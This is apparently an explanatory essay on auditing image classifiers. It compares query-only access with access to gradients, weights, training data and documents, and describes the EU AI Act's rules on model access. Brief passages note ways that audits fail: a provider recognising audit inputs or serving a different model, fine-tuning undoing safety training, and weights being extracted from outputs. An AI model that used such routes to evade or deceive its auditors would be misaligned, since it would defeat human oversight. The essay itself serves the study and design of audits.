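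The objection to explanations is weaker for edited images than for many other methods. Casper and colleagues cite research in which counterfactual explanations failed to identify what caused a model's decision, but an edited pair can establish a cause if it meets the three conditions for a causal effect. Checking the edit is the difficult part, and access to the classifier's weights doesn't help with that.

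Language models and image classifiers differ most in what fine-tuning can recover. Developers train language models not to output harmful knowledge, but further training on a few examples can undo this. An image classifier can only return the classes on its list, so fine-tuning has little hidden knowledge to recover.

### The case for queries as the minimum

Cen and Alur compare four things an auditor could examine: the training data, the training procedure, the "skeleton" (the architecture without its weights) and the trained model. They argue that only the trained model gives conclusive evidence about the system people will use, because the same data and architecture can produce very different models, as happened with the waterbird networks.

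Queries are the weakest form of access to the trained model, but Cen and Alur see several advantages in them. The developer reveals little about how the model works. The auditor can test situations that have not yet occurred, including before the model's release, and can reuse the same test when the developer changes the architecture. In the melanoma study by Rahman and colleagues, for example, the audit with generated images, unlike TCAV, worked the same way for every architecture.

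The results of a black-box audit can differ from a system's behaviour in practice, because a provider can recognise audit pictures or give customers a different model. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they describe these results as "guaranteed to be faithful" to that behaviour. They are comparing AI systems with human recruiters, who can easily hide their preferences during an audit, but they also list manipulation among the problems for future work. Queries carry security risks too, since attackers have recovered the weights of small networks from outputs alone.

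### Who has to prove what?

Cen and Alur allow that an auditor may need more than queries. To decide how much more, they treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor writes the requirement as a function $g$ of the classifier $f$, and $f$ complies if $g(f) \le 0$. For example, if the requirement is that water raises the waterbird score by at most 0.1 on average, then $g(f) = R - 0.1$, where $R$ is the average rise.

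The auditor also has to choose whether to presume that the classifier complies. Suppose the limit on the average rise is 0.1, and 100 random pairs give an average of 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the standard error is 0.02. In a test at the usual 5% level, an auditor who presumes compliance fails the classifier only if the average is above about 0.133, so it passes. An auditor who presumes non-compliance passes the classifier only if the average is below about 0.067, so it fails.

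This choice affects how much access owners will offer. If the law presumes compliance, the auditor has to prove a violation, and the owner benefits from providing as little evidence as possible. If the law presumes non-compliance, the owner needs to convince the auditor and has a reason to open up the system. Cen and Alur criticise a New York City law on automated hiring tools because the city's rules require "statistically significant" bias audits without saying which presumption applies. (A significant result can only reject a presumption, so under a presumption of compliance a fair tool could never produce one except by chance.)

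### Where the two positions meet

Both papers accept that queries are useful but cannot answer every question. Cen and Alur write that auditors cannot learn a developer's intentions or working practices from queries, and they cite Casper and colleagues on how deeper access helps correct faults. The two papers differ mainly on where to start. Cen and Alur would begin with queries and add only the access a particular test requires. They think access to the whole training pipeline is often unnecessary, partly because an audit that has to work for many systems cannot be tailored to each one. Casper and colleagues would make deeper access the norm wherever society wants a high level of scrutiny.

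Much of this disagreement depends on the requirement. An average effect can be estimated from a random sample of outputs. Cen and Alur's examples also include a limit on the worst case:

$$g(f) = \max_{x \in S} \ell(f(x), x) - \eta$$

Here $\ell$ measures the harm of an output, $S$ is a set of inputs and $\eta$ is the largest harm allowed. If $S$ contains all photographs of birds, queries alone can disprove compliance but not prove it, so Casper and colleagues' arguments become much stronger.

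In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, extra queries improved estimates of an average more than deeper access did, but deeper access helped expose dishonest answers. The usefulness of deeper access also depends on the available tools. The score-based melanoma audit found more of the planted concepts than TCAV did, and UNBOX described classes as well as or better than some methods with access to weights. Using more access therefore doesn't necessarily make an audit better, though these comparisons don't show that weights are useless, since an auditor who has them can still run every black-box test.

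### What each kind of access would settle

For the waterbird classifier, each further kind of access would answer a different question.

| Added access | Question it can answer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Which tiny pixel changes alter this mallard's label? | If the search finds none, whether any exist |
| Activations | Does a certain unit respond to water? | Whether the unit affects the score |
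| Weights | Does deleting that unit remove the reliance on water? | Whether another explanation of the network fits equally well |
| Training data | How many waterbirds have water behind them? | How much this network relies on water |
| Developer's documents | How did the developer collect the photographs, and which faults are known? | Whether the documents are complete and accurate |

Access to the weights would also help with the certificate's last limitation, that the auditor could not verify which model customers use. An auditor with a copy of the approved model can run it on 299 new pictures and send the same pictures to the public service as an ordinary customer. If the labels agree on every picture, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the two models disagree on fewer than 1% of such pictures.

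Data can be more useful than weights for explaining why a classifier relies on something. Google's expert panel could make sense of the corneal ring's effect on predicted blood sugar only because it knew how a screening programme had selected patients. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used training datasets that found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse, that others had overlooked. Querying a finished model could not have established that this material was in the data.

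The developer's internal test results help the auditor decide what to test. If the developer has already tested birds on water thoroughly, the auditor can spend the budget on reeds, lighting and camera angles. The auditor should still repeat a few of the developer's tests, because the developer chose what to report.

### Deeper access without handing over the model

Developers worry that an auditor who sees the weights might leak them. This is a reasonable concern for image classifiers, which are easy to copy because their files are small. ResNet50's weights take up only about 100 megabytes. Casper and colleagues describe several arrangements that reduce the risk.

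The auditor can work through an interface that runs white-box methods on the developer's servers and returns only the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box access". To measure how a unit responds to water, for example, the auditor would upload pictures and an analysis program and receive the unit's average activations. In a related proposal, the auditor gets full access to a mock model and mock data, uses them to write the tests, and submits the tests to be run on the real model and data. For a bird classifier, the mock model could be a public network with the same architecture.

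Deciding which results are safe to return is difficult. Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small subset of the weights would pose little risk, but that sharing the products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the model. If one connection contributes 0.6 to a neuron and the incoming activation is 0.3, the weight must be 2. Gradients can be just as revealing. In ResNet50, the gradient of a class's logit with respect to the averaged activations of the last layer is that class's list of 2,048 weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for developers to object to a request and have someone rule on it. They describe designing an interface that is both secure and flexible as an open research problem.

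Auditors could instead work on the developer's premises, on computers from which they cannot copy the model. This gives them more freedom to follow up unexpected results. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who visit nuclear facilities. Financial auditing offers legal precedents such as confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that, with similar rules, auditors might pose no greater risk than the developer's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

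These arrangements protect the developer more than the auditor. If the developer runs the auditor's program, the auditor has to trust that it ran on the deployed model, unless the developer provides a cryptographic proof.

### What European law grants

The European Union's AI Act gives some auditors a right to deeper access, but only as a last resort. The auditors in question are notified bodies, organisations that member states designate to assess products. The European Commission's edition of *Annex VII* sets out what they can examine:

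1. The notified body studies the provider's technical documentation.
2. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, limited to what it needs for its task. The provider can grant this access remotely.
3. It can demand further evidence or tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
4. It can request the trained model, including the relevant parameters, if this is necessary to assess conformity and all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. It has to give reasons, and laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

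The notified body can also visit the premises where the provider develops and tests the system. The annex does not mention queries separately, but the notified body would presumably need them for its own tests.

The annex doesn't define when other means are insufficient. If a requirement concerned the average effect of a concept, a notified body would probably struggle to justify asking for the weights. It would have a better case if it had to assess resistance to attacks, because gradients make the test much stronger.

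The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates and clarified which systems the access rules cover. According to the explainer *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the original dates were 2 August 2026 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products.

| Type of system | Example with images | Provider's duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems on the list of high-risk uses | Software that infers emotions from faces | 2 December 2027 |
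| High-risk AI in certain regulated products, including medical devices | A melanoma classifier that needs outside assessment as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

Biometrics is currently the only area on the list of high-risk uses for which the Act can require assessment by a notified body. Medical devices are assessed under their own regulation, but the amended Act adds the rules on data, further tests and access to the model. From August 2028, a notified body assessing a melanoma classifier could, if it met the conditions in the fourth step, demand the kind of access that some developers refused DeGrave and colleagues. Academic researchers would still have no such right under Annex VII.

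The rules generally apply to systems already on the market before these dates only after a significant change in design. Some product laws let manufacturers who follow approved standards assess their own products, and they can still do so if they also follow standards covering the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws make some of the Act's requirements unnecessary. It cannot limit the access rules, but a notified body with fewer requirements to check would have fewer grounds for requesting the model.

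An ordinary bird classifier falls into neither group. But if it were part of a very large online platform, the Commission's AI Office would supervise its compliance with the Act. The 2026 regulation lets the AI Office order providers to give access to their systems and explain them. It also lets the Office appoint independent experts and auditors to help, so an outside auditor appointed this way could get deeper access.
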